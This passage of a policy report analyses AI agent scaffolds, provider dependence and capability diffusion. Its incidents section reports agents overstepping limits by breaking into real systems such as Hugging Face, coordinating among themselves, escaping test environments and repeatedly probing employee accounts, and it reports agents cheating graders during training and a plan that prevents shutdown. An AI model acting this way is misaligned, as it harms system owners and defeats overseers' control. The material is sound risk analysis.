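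Developers have since trained some of these techniques into the models. Reasoning models no longer need a special prompt to work step by step, and most new models already know how to call tools. The performance gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds is therefore much smaller than it used to be. In 2025, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70 per cent for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, so that differences in scaffolds don't affect the scores.

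### Two puzzle tests

Scaffolds can still matter a great deal on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In February 2026, one independent researcher held the highest verified score. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts a model works from the grids as text, in others it works from a picture, and in others it writes a program to transform the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then review all the attempts and the reasoning behind them, and choose two answers.

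Land's system scored 72.9 per cent, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9 per cent, at $1.90 per puzzle. Land also used Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the 20-point improvement didn't come only from the scaffold, but GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all of the judging. Land built the system over several months with AI assistance.

His lead lasted nine days, until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, up from 45.1 for an earlier preview. Deep Think uses a lot of computation on each answer, so Google may have built something like Land's approach into its product. Either way, a large developer's single release surpassed what an outsider had achieved through months of work on a scaffold. Land expects the gap between systems like his and the best single model to narrow as models improve.

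He also found that more elaborate scaffolding could lower the score. Telling the models how to reason, or having them refine their answers repeatedly, made the attempts too similar. A scaffold can pick out a correct answer that a model produces only occasionally, but it helps much less when the models never produce one, and on one puzzle all 29 attempts were wrong.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same organisation, ARC Prize, is closer to an agent's work. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for one model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can keep information from earlier in the game only by writing it down. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between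 turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When both run at maximum effort, the harness accounts for a 36-point difference, and the better result is also cheaper. The difference is even larger when the model does little reasoning, presumably because preserved memory saves it from working everything out again.

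The headline of The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. The article mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness therefore added 55 points, more than the better harness did afterwards. We can't tell from these scores how well Sol would have done with the Provider Adapter.

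The Provider Adapter depends on reasoning that OpenAI stores and hides from users, so it comes with access to the model and isn't something any outsider could write.

A strong model can write part of its own scaffold, so a builder who has one needs less skill. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for combat, a third to predict where the patrols would go, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

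Scaffolding can make a small model useful too. A small open model that plays by writing and running Python code won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 contest for open-source ARC-AGI-3 agents. Its builders, Tufa Labs, translated each game into variables that a program can manipulate. That helps with a test whose format is known in advance, but a very different task would require similar work again.

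### What this means for dangerous tasks

Neither test measures whether an agent could cause harm. Land's system chooses between answers and doesn't act on anything. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and planning, which a hacker also needs, but ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear endings. A company's network changes while an intruder is inside it, and one clumsy command may alert the people defending it.

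There is better evidence that changing the model affects hacking ability. Willison reports OpenAI's figures for two tests of how well models exploit software flaws. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol scored 78.5 per cent. On ExploitGym, they scored 42.4 and 30.3 per cent. These are the developer's claims, and they don't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. A proper test would run one model in several scaffolds on the same set of attacks, then repeat this with a weaker model.

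A simple calculation suggests what such an experiment might find. AISI's largest simulated attack has 32 steps. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*³². If a better scaffold detects each failure and lets the agent try once more, the probability of completing a step rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Chance of completing each step | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, two tries per step |
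|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 50% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The scaffold turns the stronger model from an unreliable attacker into a dangerous one, while the weaker model remains nearly useless. Retries don't help if a model can never do one of the steps. GLM-5.2's stall after the 11th step may be an example. Real attackers also don't always get another try, because a failed attempt may expose them.

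### Turning a predictor into an agent

Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, but a short program can use those estimates to act. Let *x* be a description of the situation, *g* a goal and *a* a possible action. The program gets P(*g* | *x*, *a*) from Scientist AI, which is the probability that the goal will be achieved if somebody takes that action. It does this for several actions and carries out the one with the highest probability.

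For the broken calendar, an ordinary language model could suggest three repairs. The predictor might estimate that the calendar will work correctly with probability 0.15 after the first repair, 0.40 after the second and 0.85 after the third (these numbers are invented). The program makes the third repair, runs the tests, adds the results to *x* and queries the predictor again. If it considers 20 actions at each of 30 steps, it needs only 600 queries. On longer tasks, the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards, so *x* must also specify that the same program will choose the later steps.

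Bengio and colleagues describe the crucial part of this conversion in section 3.7.5 of their 2025 paper. Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, but they acknowledge that someone who wanted an agent could put its earlier outputs and new observations into the next query. The memory would then be in the text, as it is in mini-SWE-agent. They advise against doing this when the system is supposed to be non-agentic, but anyone who controls the system can ignore that advice.

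Bengio and colleagues also warn, in section 3.7.2, that just asking for a plan can bring back some agency. The plan most likely to achieve a goal may include steps that nobody wanted. If the goal is to keep a computer service running for a year, for example, an effective plan might include preventing people from switching it off. The predictor's most accurate answer can therefore be dangerous even if the predictor doesn't care about the service. They would counter this partly by having a second instance check whether an answer could cause harm before anyone sees it.

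By 2026, Bengio wanted to turn the model into an agent deliberately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested asking for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal, *g*, and a safety goal, *s*. If *s* means that no serious harm occurs, the program would look for actions with a high P(*g* and *s* | *x*, *a*).

Any predictor makes mistakes, and a system that searches hard for high-scoring actions will tend to find those mistakes. It might choose a harmful action because the predictor wrongly rates it as safe, just as a jailbreak works by using prompts that a model's safeguards fail to recognise. Bengio would use a single neural network both to choose actions and to predict harm. Its developers could then train it not to favour actions where its predictions of harm are unreliable, and it would reject questions when it detected that it couldn't answer them well.

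Bengio claims that such an agent would have only an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random weights could achieve only by extraordinary luck. The claim doesn't cover misuse, and it holds only if the developer controls both parts of the system. Bengio says the situation is hopeless when somebody else builds an agent specifically to defeat the guardrail. It is even easier for somebody with the weights to delete *s* from the question.

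Wiblin mentioned in the interview that critics had thought a predictor was too easy to convert into an agent. Some even doubt that the distinction between the two means much. If somebody always plays the move that a chess program rates highest, the program becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. On this view, conversion could happen almost by accident, because people will naturally ask a predictor what they should do and then do it.

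Others reply that training still makes a difference. Training rewards an ordinary agent for the results of its actions, and so favours any behaviour that produces those results, including deception. A true predictor's answers should depend only on what is likely to be true, whatever people then do with them. A researcher who takes its advice therefore isn't dealing with a system that is trying to steer them.

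That reply is fairly convincing about accidents, because a careful laboratory can decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. It doesn't apply to a hostile builder, who would find the conversion about as easy as writing mini-SWE-agent. A capable Scientist AI is therefore as sensitive as an ordinary frontier model of the same ability, and publishing its weights would let more people build dangerous agents.

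### Counting the people who have a good enough model

Almost anyone who can program can write an agent loop, and everyone else can download one. So the number of people and organisations able to build dangerous agents is roughly the number with access to a sufficiently capable model. If only closed models are capable enough, that number depends on which customers their providers accept. Once an open-weight model is capable enough, anyone who can pay for a server has access.

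Better scaffolds increase the number of actors able to build dangerous agents by lowering the ability a model needs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these figures imply that frontier models improve as though their compute grew fiftyfold a year. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would then be worth about five months of progress (ln 5 / ln 50 = 0.41 years), which is similar to the lag between open and closed models. On a task where the scaffold helped that much, a builder with an open-weight model might match the best closed model running in a simple loop.

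The 2023 estimates probably exaggerate how much a scaffold can add to a current model on ordinary programming tasks, but Astra's results show that the gain can still be large on other tasks. Developers also can't test a model with scaffolds that don't exist yet, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures while a model still seems somewhat less capable than the level they consider dangerous. The developer of a closed model can add those measures later if a better scaffold appears, but the buffer for an open-weight model has to be large enough at release to allow for every scaffold people write afterwards.

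## How far agent builders depend on a few model providers

Many companies that sell AI agents rent access to a closed model instead of training their own or running an open-weight one, so they need a provider that will accept them as customers. If a few providers serve nearly all of these companies, those providers could restrain thousands of builders who have never agreed to hold back.

### Which models the agents use

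*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. It reports that nearly all of them rely on three families of closed models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Fewer builders than this depend on another company's model. The model providers themselves make several of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Companies incorporated in China make another five, and Chinese developers generally run their own models. The remaining builders depend on their providers to different degrees. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates office work, supports only OpenAI's models, so HubSpot would have to rework the product if OpenAI dropped it. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between providers, so those customers could switch to another model.

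The Index counts products and doesn't measure how much people use each model. For example, the coding tool Cursor offered GPT models for years, but by August 2026 they handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic, according to its co-founder Michael Truell.

Staufer and colleagues also included only agents that the public could use without programming skills, and that were popular or came from a large or prominent developer. This excluded home-made agents that run on downloaded weights. They finished collecting agents before Z.ai and Moonshot published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The Index is good evidence that commercial agents depend on a few providers, but much weaker evidence about the agents a criminal would build.

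### What a provider can do to a builder

Model providers set the terms on which others can use their models. Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", as The Hacker News (2026) reports. OpenAI negotiates custom contracts with large partners, and its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time if Cursor changed owners.

A provider's terms are useful only if it knows who its customers are. After the American government's order of June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off two models for everybody because it couldn't check its users' nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic apply a stricter check to their best hacking models by requiring registration, so being an ordinary customer of either company isn't enough to get them.

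A provider can also monitor what its customers' agents do. A scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so if an agent is using the model to break into a network, the provider receives a running record of the break-in, including the output of each command. But a person or program has to notice the attack. Many businesses don't want providers to keep their data, and The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) mentions that Cursor's arrangements for this were part of its appeal. An attacker could also divide the work between several providers so that each sees only a part that looks harmless.

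When a provider suspects misuse, it can refuse the request or suspend the account, as Anthropic did with the accounts linked to biological weapons. Refusals can also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

The person giving an agent its instructions often isn't the provider's customer. For example, HubSpot buys access from OpenAI, HubSpot's customers set up agents, and their employees use them. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the business using it can fully see what the other contributes. They also found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when someone reached a usage limit. OpenAI could stop one bad user by cutting off HubSpot, but that would also harm every honest business on the platform.

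Finally, a provider can withdraw the model. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 from its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. Any program that requests them after that date gets an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day, so a builder can lose its own work along with the model. Google instead planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An agent would keep working, but with a model that its builder hadn't chosen or tested.

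These retirements are routine, and OpenAI gave six months' notice and recommended more capable replacements. They still show how little control a builder has over a rented model, whereas a builder who runs a model on their own server can decide when to retire it.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and it became popular partly because developers could choose between models from several companies. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so the purchase would put a large customer of OpenAI under the control of one of OpenAI's rivals.

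SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also says it has to be more careful about how customers use Astra, its upcoming model. Cursor would keep access to existing models for the longest notice period in the contract but get no new ones.

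Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He had a reason to make the loss sound small when he gave the 5 per cent figure, but Cursor clearly had other models to use:

- Anthropic's Claude was already available in Cursor, as were models from other providers.
- SpaceX said in June that it had spent months training a model jointly with Cursor, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the release of Grok 4.5 in July, trained alongside Cursor and available on all of Cursor's plans. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", which is the developer's own claim.
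- Cursor had built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

Developers would still have had access even to OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could install OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor, or enter a personal API key, a code that charges their requests to their own OpenAI account. The key would have worked for chat and for agents in the editor, but not for automations or agents running in the background. The cutoff would therefore have restricted some of the uses that need the least human attention, though developers could have moved those to another model.

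OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. At the end of the month SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

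OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about the new protections. The article cites TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. Neither company has confirmed this.

The effect of a cutoff can't be known, since it didn't happen, but it probably couldn't have stopped Cursor. If Truell's figure is right, about 95 per cent of the traffic already went to other models, and SpaceX could train more models of its own. By threatening a cutoff, OpenAI seems to have gained some influence over the terms on which Cursor used its models, but none over whether Cursor built agents.

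Every provider has reasons to refuse a terrorist, whereas other providers didn't have to share OpenAI's objection to Cursor's new owner. A criminal could also use a model that wouldn't satisfy Cursor's paying developers, as long as it was capable enough for the crime. If all the closed providers refused, that would hurt a criminal only if open-weight models weren't good enough.

Governments can also put some pressure on companies over their use of open models. UA.News reports that Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese ones. Such pressure may work on an American company that wants to stay on good terms with Congress, but anyone else who has downloaded the weights still has them.

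### Rivals that train on the leaders' answers

Some companies distil a provider's model by training a competing model on its answers. Companies often legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic says they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest business customers must exceed. To catch such a campaign, a provider has to notice that thousands of apparently separate customers are working together.

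The price of the answers is unlikely to deter developers. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long (an invented figure) and cost $10 per million tokens, the price TecAdmin lists for GPT-5's output, the answers would have cost about $260,000. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, more than 500 times as much.

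Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures come from its own investigation. The claim about xAI is better supported, because Musk admitted it under oath and against his own interest. His admission also shows that the practice isn't confined to China. OpenAI hasn't said it suspected that SpaceX would use Cursor to collect more training data, but that suspicion would explain why the December agreement covers the models' outputs as well as the models.

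Nobody knows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. If a rough estimate by the think tank IFP is right, ending distillation completely would add six and a half months to the American lead over Chinese companies, doubling it, and blocking half of the benefit would add a little over three months. But followers also learn from published research, and providers can't prevent that by suspending accounts.

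A provider that discovers distillation can close the accounts, but it can't remove what the other model has already learned. Models built from that one can then acquire the same abilities. If Kimi K2.5 was trained partly on Claude's answers, for example, then Cursor acquired some of Claude's ability when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic's terms had no effect on what Cursor did with it.

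A company that keeps a model to itself also slows the followers who would have distilled it. Selling the model only to customers whose identity the company has checked should also slow them somewhat. But restricting sales reduces the company's revenue, and its rivals may take the customers it turns away.

### When a refusal stops a builder

Someone who wants to use an agent for an attack can apply to one provider after another. If each of *n* providers independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger and refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

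| Providers | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |

Having few providers therefore helps, and so does cooperation between them. If the first refusal led every other provider to refuse, the attacker's chance of getting through would stay at 10 per cent however many providers there were. This works only if the attacker can't return under another name. Trying under seven convincing identities would raise the chance to 52 per cent, so an attacker who can open thousands of fraudulent accounts will probably get through.

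The calculation also wrongly assumes that all providers are equally careful. According to Park (2026), SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 without any safety documentation. Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework for only half of the 30 agents, and for only one of the five Chinese ones. A published framework doesn't prove that a company screens its customers well, but providers with such different attitudes to safety are unlikely to refuse the same people. A dangerous customer needs only one provider to accept them, so the least careful provider largely determines whether they can use a closed model.

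If an open-weight model can do the job, the chance of access is 100 per cent. Suppose all the closed providers ban a group that needs a new hacking ability. If open models match that ability four to seven months later, the ban delays the group by that long. It doesn't delay a group that needs only what GLM-5.3 can already do. A ban by all the closed providers is most useful for the newest abilities, and the providers have to act before the delay ends.

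Providers may also hesitate to act against a company they depend on. Park reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and that Google pays $920 million. Anthropic would find it awkward to cut off Cursor, because SpaceX owns Cursor and runs a data centre that Anthropic needs. Nothing suggests that this dependence has changed a safety decision so far, but a plan that relies on providers to police their customers should allow for the possibility.

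None of this restrains the providers themselves. OpenAI could suspend every suspicious customer and still run dangerous agents of its own, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Dependence on providers reduces the number of builders who can act without anyone's consent, but those who still can are the companies with the most capable models.

### Who decides on a ban

Critics can fairly object that this arrangement gives a few private companies a great deal of power over everyone else. If most businesses come to depend on agents, a provider could ruin a business by closing its account. The provider chooses the rules, judges whether the customer has broken them, and may sell a competing product.

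All of this was true in Cursor's case. OpenAI sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". OpenAI also had a genuine complaint, since it had good reason to expect further breaches of contract. Its commercial interests and its stated concerns both favored withdrawal, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each had contributed to the decision. The December agreement didn't make this clearer, because the new protections may have solved the problem, or the notice may have been partly a way to bargain for better terms.

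Staufer and colleagues also warn about concentrated platform power. When many agents share a model, a price rise, an outage or a decline in the model's safety affects all of them at once. But they also see an advantage, because evaluators can focus on testing a handful of models thoroughly.

Competition between providers is the usual protection against an unfair ban. Cursor, for example, could use Claude or Grok instead of arguing with OpenAI. But a dangerous customer can switch providers too. Providers could prevent this by sharing a list of banned customers, though a business listed by mistake would then have only open-weight models left. Customers would therefore need more protection against unfair bans as providers cooperated more closely.

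Governments could require providers to give written reasons for a safety ban, to keep such bans separate from commercial disputes, and to let an outside body hear appeals. They would also have to accept limits on their own power, since a government ordered the shutdown of two of Anthropic's models in June. Appeals could come after the suspension, so a provider could still act within minutes. An honest company would lose some business while it waited for a decision, but could claim compensation if it won.

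## Whether the danger lies at the frontier or at a fixed level of capability

When closed providers refuse a dangerous customer, they mostly withhold the newest abilities, because anyone can soon get the older ones from open-weight models. The refusal therefore helps less if the older abilities are still dangerous.

Some capabilities may stay dangerous however much other models improve. If a model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, it will still be able to do so in five years, when far better models exist. Every gain in efficiency then lets more builders reach that fixed level without being near the frontier.

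Other abilities are dangerous only while the attacker is ahead of the target's defences. A thief gains nothing from a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software if the bank has already used an equally good model to find and fix it. Suppose a bank's defences reflect what the best models could do three months ago, and a hospital's reflect what they could do fourteen months ago. An attacker whose open-weight model is six months behind the frontier can beat the hospital but not the bank, which is threatened only by builders less than three months behind. If the attacker, bank and hospital all keep the same distance from the frontier, this stays true, so efficiency gains alone don't add dangerous builders.

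If most of the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, restraint by the leading developers only delays it. Supervising a few developers could address much more of the danger if it comes from agents improving faster than defenders can adapt.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance, *p*, that the developer gets from those operations:

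*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Their account divides actors into three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, can spend a good deal but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small projects. A model gains a given "Capability X" when its performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can afford to reach the threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals. By then, the large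 investors' models are well beyond X because of the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and that these capabilities will then spread. In the meantime, these investors may be able to use their better models to protect people from weaker ones.

The analysis begins with three simplifying assumptions: each group's spending stays constant, all groups benefit equally from better methods, and each group can use only the models it trains itself. Relaxing the first two favours the leading groups, whose spending has grown fastest and who keep many of their methods secret. Relaxing the third helps everyone else, who can rent, download or steal models they could not have trained.

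The leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little. If an attacker's model reached such a ceiling, defenders could no longer beat it with a more capable model, although they could still run many more copies.

Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large investor. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar specialised models could help people develop biological weapons. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a training run would have to be a hundred times larger than AlphaFold's before it even had to be reported.

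### A timeline for one capability

Suppose a leading developer first reaches capability X on 1 January 2027, with a training run that costs $1 billion. A secondary actor can afford a $10 million run, and an individual can afford a $10,000 one. These figures are invented, but the rates below come from estimates earlier in the report. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing each year, the cost of reaching X falls about fifteenfold a year. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold.

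| Who gets capability X, and how | Cost falls 15-fold a year | Cost falls 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, by training | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Secondary actor, by training | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Individual, by training | April 2031 | September 2034 |
| Anyone who can rent a large enough server, by downloading | May to August 2027 | May to August 2027 |

The last row assumes that an open-weight model matches the leader after four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured for hacking. Even with the faster fall in cost, the secondary actor gets X only about a year earlier by downloading than by training, while the individual gets it more than three and a half years earlier. Open weights therefore remove most of the delay between a medium-sized company getting X and a person with a rented server getting it, though the leading developer still gets it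 first.

The performance effect continues throughout. By September 2028, on the faster schedule, a developer that still spent $1 billion on a run could use 100 times as much compute as X requires, or about 850 times as much if its spending had grown 3.5-fold a year. That would be a great advantage if X were the ability to find flaws in software, because the developer could find and fix them before others with X did. It might be of little use if X were the ability to design a virus, since, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for something a weaker one helped to create.

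### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the main cases. An investigation by METR (2026), a research institute that tests AI agents, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

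| Whose model | What the agents reached | How many agents | Setting | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, July | About 700 attacked; about 1,200 exchanged messages | OpenAI's own hacking evaluation, with some safeguards off | Hugging Face reported a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | One reported | Not given | Australia's prime minister announced it |
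| Anthropic | Three organisations | Not given | Hacking tests with a fictional target | Anthropic reviewed its old test runs |
| Meta | One company | One model; number of agents not given | A hacking test run by Irregular | Meta disclosed it |
| Google: Gemini | Three companies, May | Not given | A hacking test run by Irregular | Google confirmed it after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |

All these models came from leading developers, as Pilz and colleagues would expect. The Hugging Face attack fits their account best. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used an improvised message board to share what they learned. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was mainly the work of an internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company had that model, and few others could have run so many agents at once.

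The Google cases fit less well. Gemini guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two it found passwords and other credentials in a public repository. A much weaker agent could have done the same. In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. None of these incidents required a frontier model, so smaller developers' agents have probably done similar things already.

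### Why we hear only about the leading developers

Leading developers run far more tests than small ones. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going through more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one break-in per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a small developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one break-in, and it would notice only if somebody checked. Leading developers also give their agents hacking tasks and turn off safeguards to see what the agents can do.

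Some of the incidents aren't independent either. Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out, and its spokesperson said Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Some entries in the table therefore reflect the same mistake.

Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports another possible cause, Bengio's hypothesis that automatic graders rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating during training. If a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. A small developer with an unreliable grader could produce the same tendency in a weaker model, so this cause has little to do with being at the frontier.

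Leading developers also face more pressure to disclose incidents. By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly listed 19, most of which happened in May or June but came to light months later. California sued the company in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported 27. No court has tested these claims, and losing control doesn't always mean an attack succeeded. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

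If the complaint is right, the public heard about only a third of the incidents at one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A lack of reported incidents at an obscure developer is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

More testing can't explain problems with products already in use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried and failed 31 times in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, which sells security for AI agents. xAI is a leading developer too, but widely used products also have more people who might notice problems and complain.

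The incidents are therefore good evidence that leading developers' agents can break into real systems, but weak evidence that other agents can't. A fairer test would give old and new models, both open and closed, the same hacking tasks and number of attempts in a sealed copy of the faulty environment. If only the newest models escaped, the danger would lie mainly at the frontier. If year-old open-weight models escaped almost as often, the leading developers' prominence in the table would mostly reflect their testing and disclosure.

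### Which models criminals use

Criminals seem to use the leading developers' models too. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, observed that most documented criminal activity with AI had so far used closed-weight models. RUSI mentions Anthropic's findings about malware and stolen credentials, and a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT. But it also warns that criminals may soon routinely use open-weight models.

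"Documented" is an important qualification, because providers can't see what criminals do with downloaded models.

For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, who said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics. The safeguards on closed models evidently didn't stop them. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. People who can get what they want from a free or cheap chatbot have little reason to run their own model.

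Juelich says none of the cases has yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These are reasons to expect fewer attacks, but they don't favour concentrating on the frontier, because a group that waits for technology to become cheap and reliable will adopt a dangerous capability after it has spread.

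### The first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions. The paper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, explained the main findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

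Casper expects the first one to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine training, filters and user monitoring, and he thinks doing this well makes consistent misuse very difficult. He estimates that removing an open-weight model's refusals, or improving its harmful abilities, costs a few thousand dollars at most.

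On this view, the best model may be less dangerous than a slightly worse one with weaker safeguards, because an attacker needs a model that is capable enough for the attack and will follow instructions to carry it out. This view is closer to the fixed-level account.

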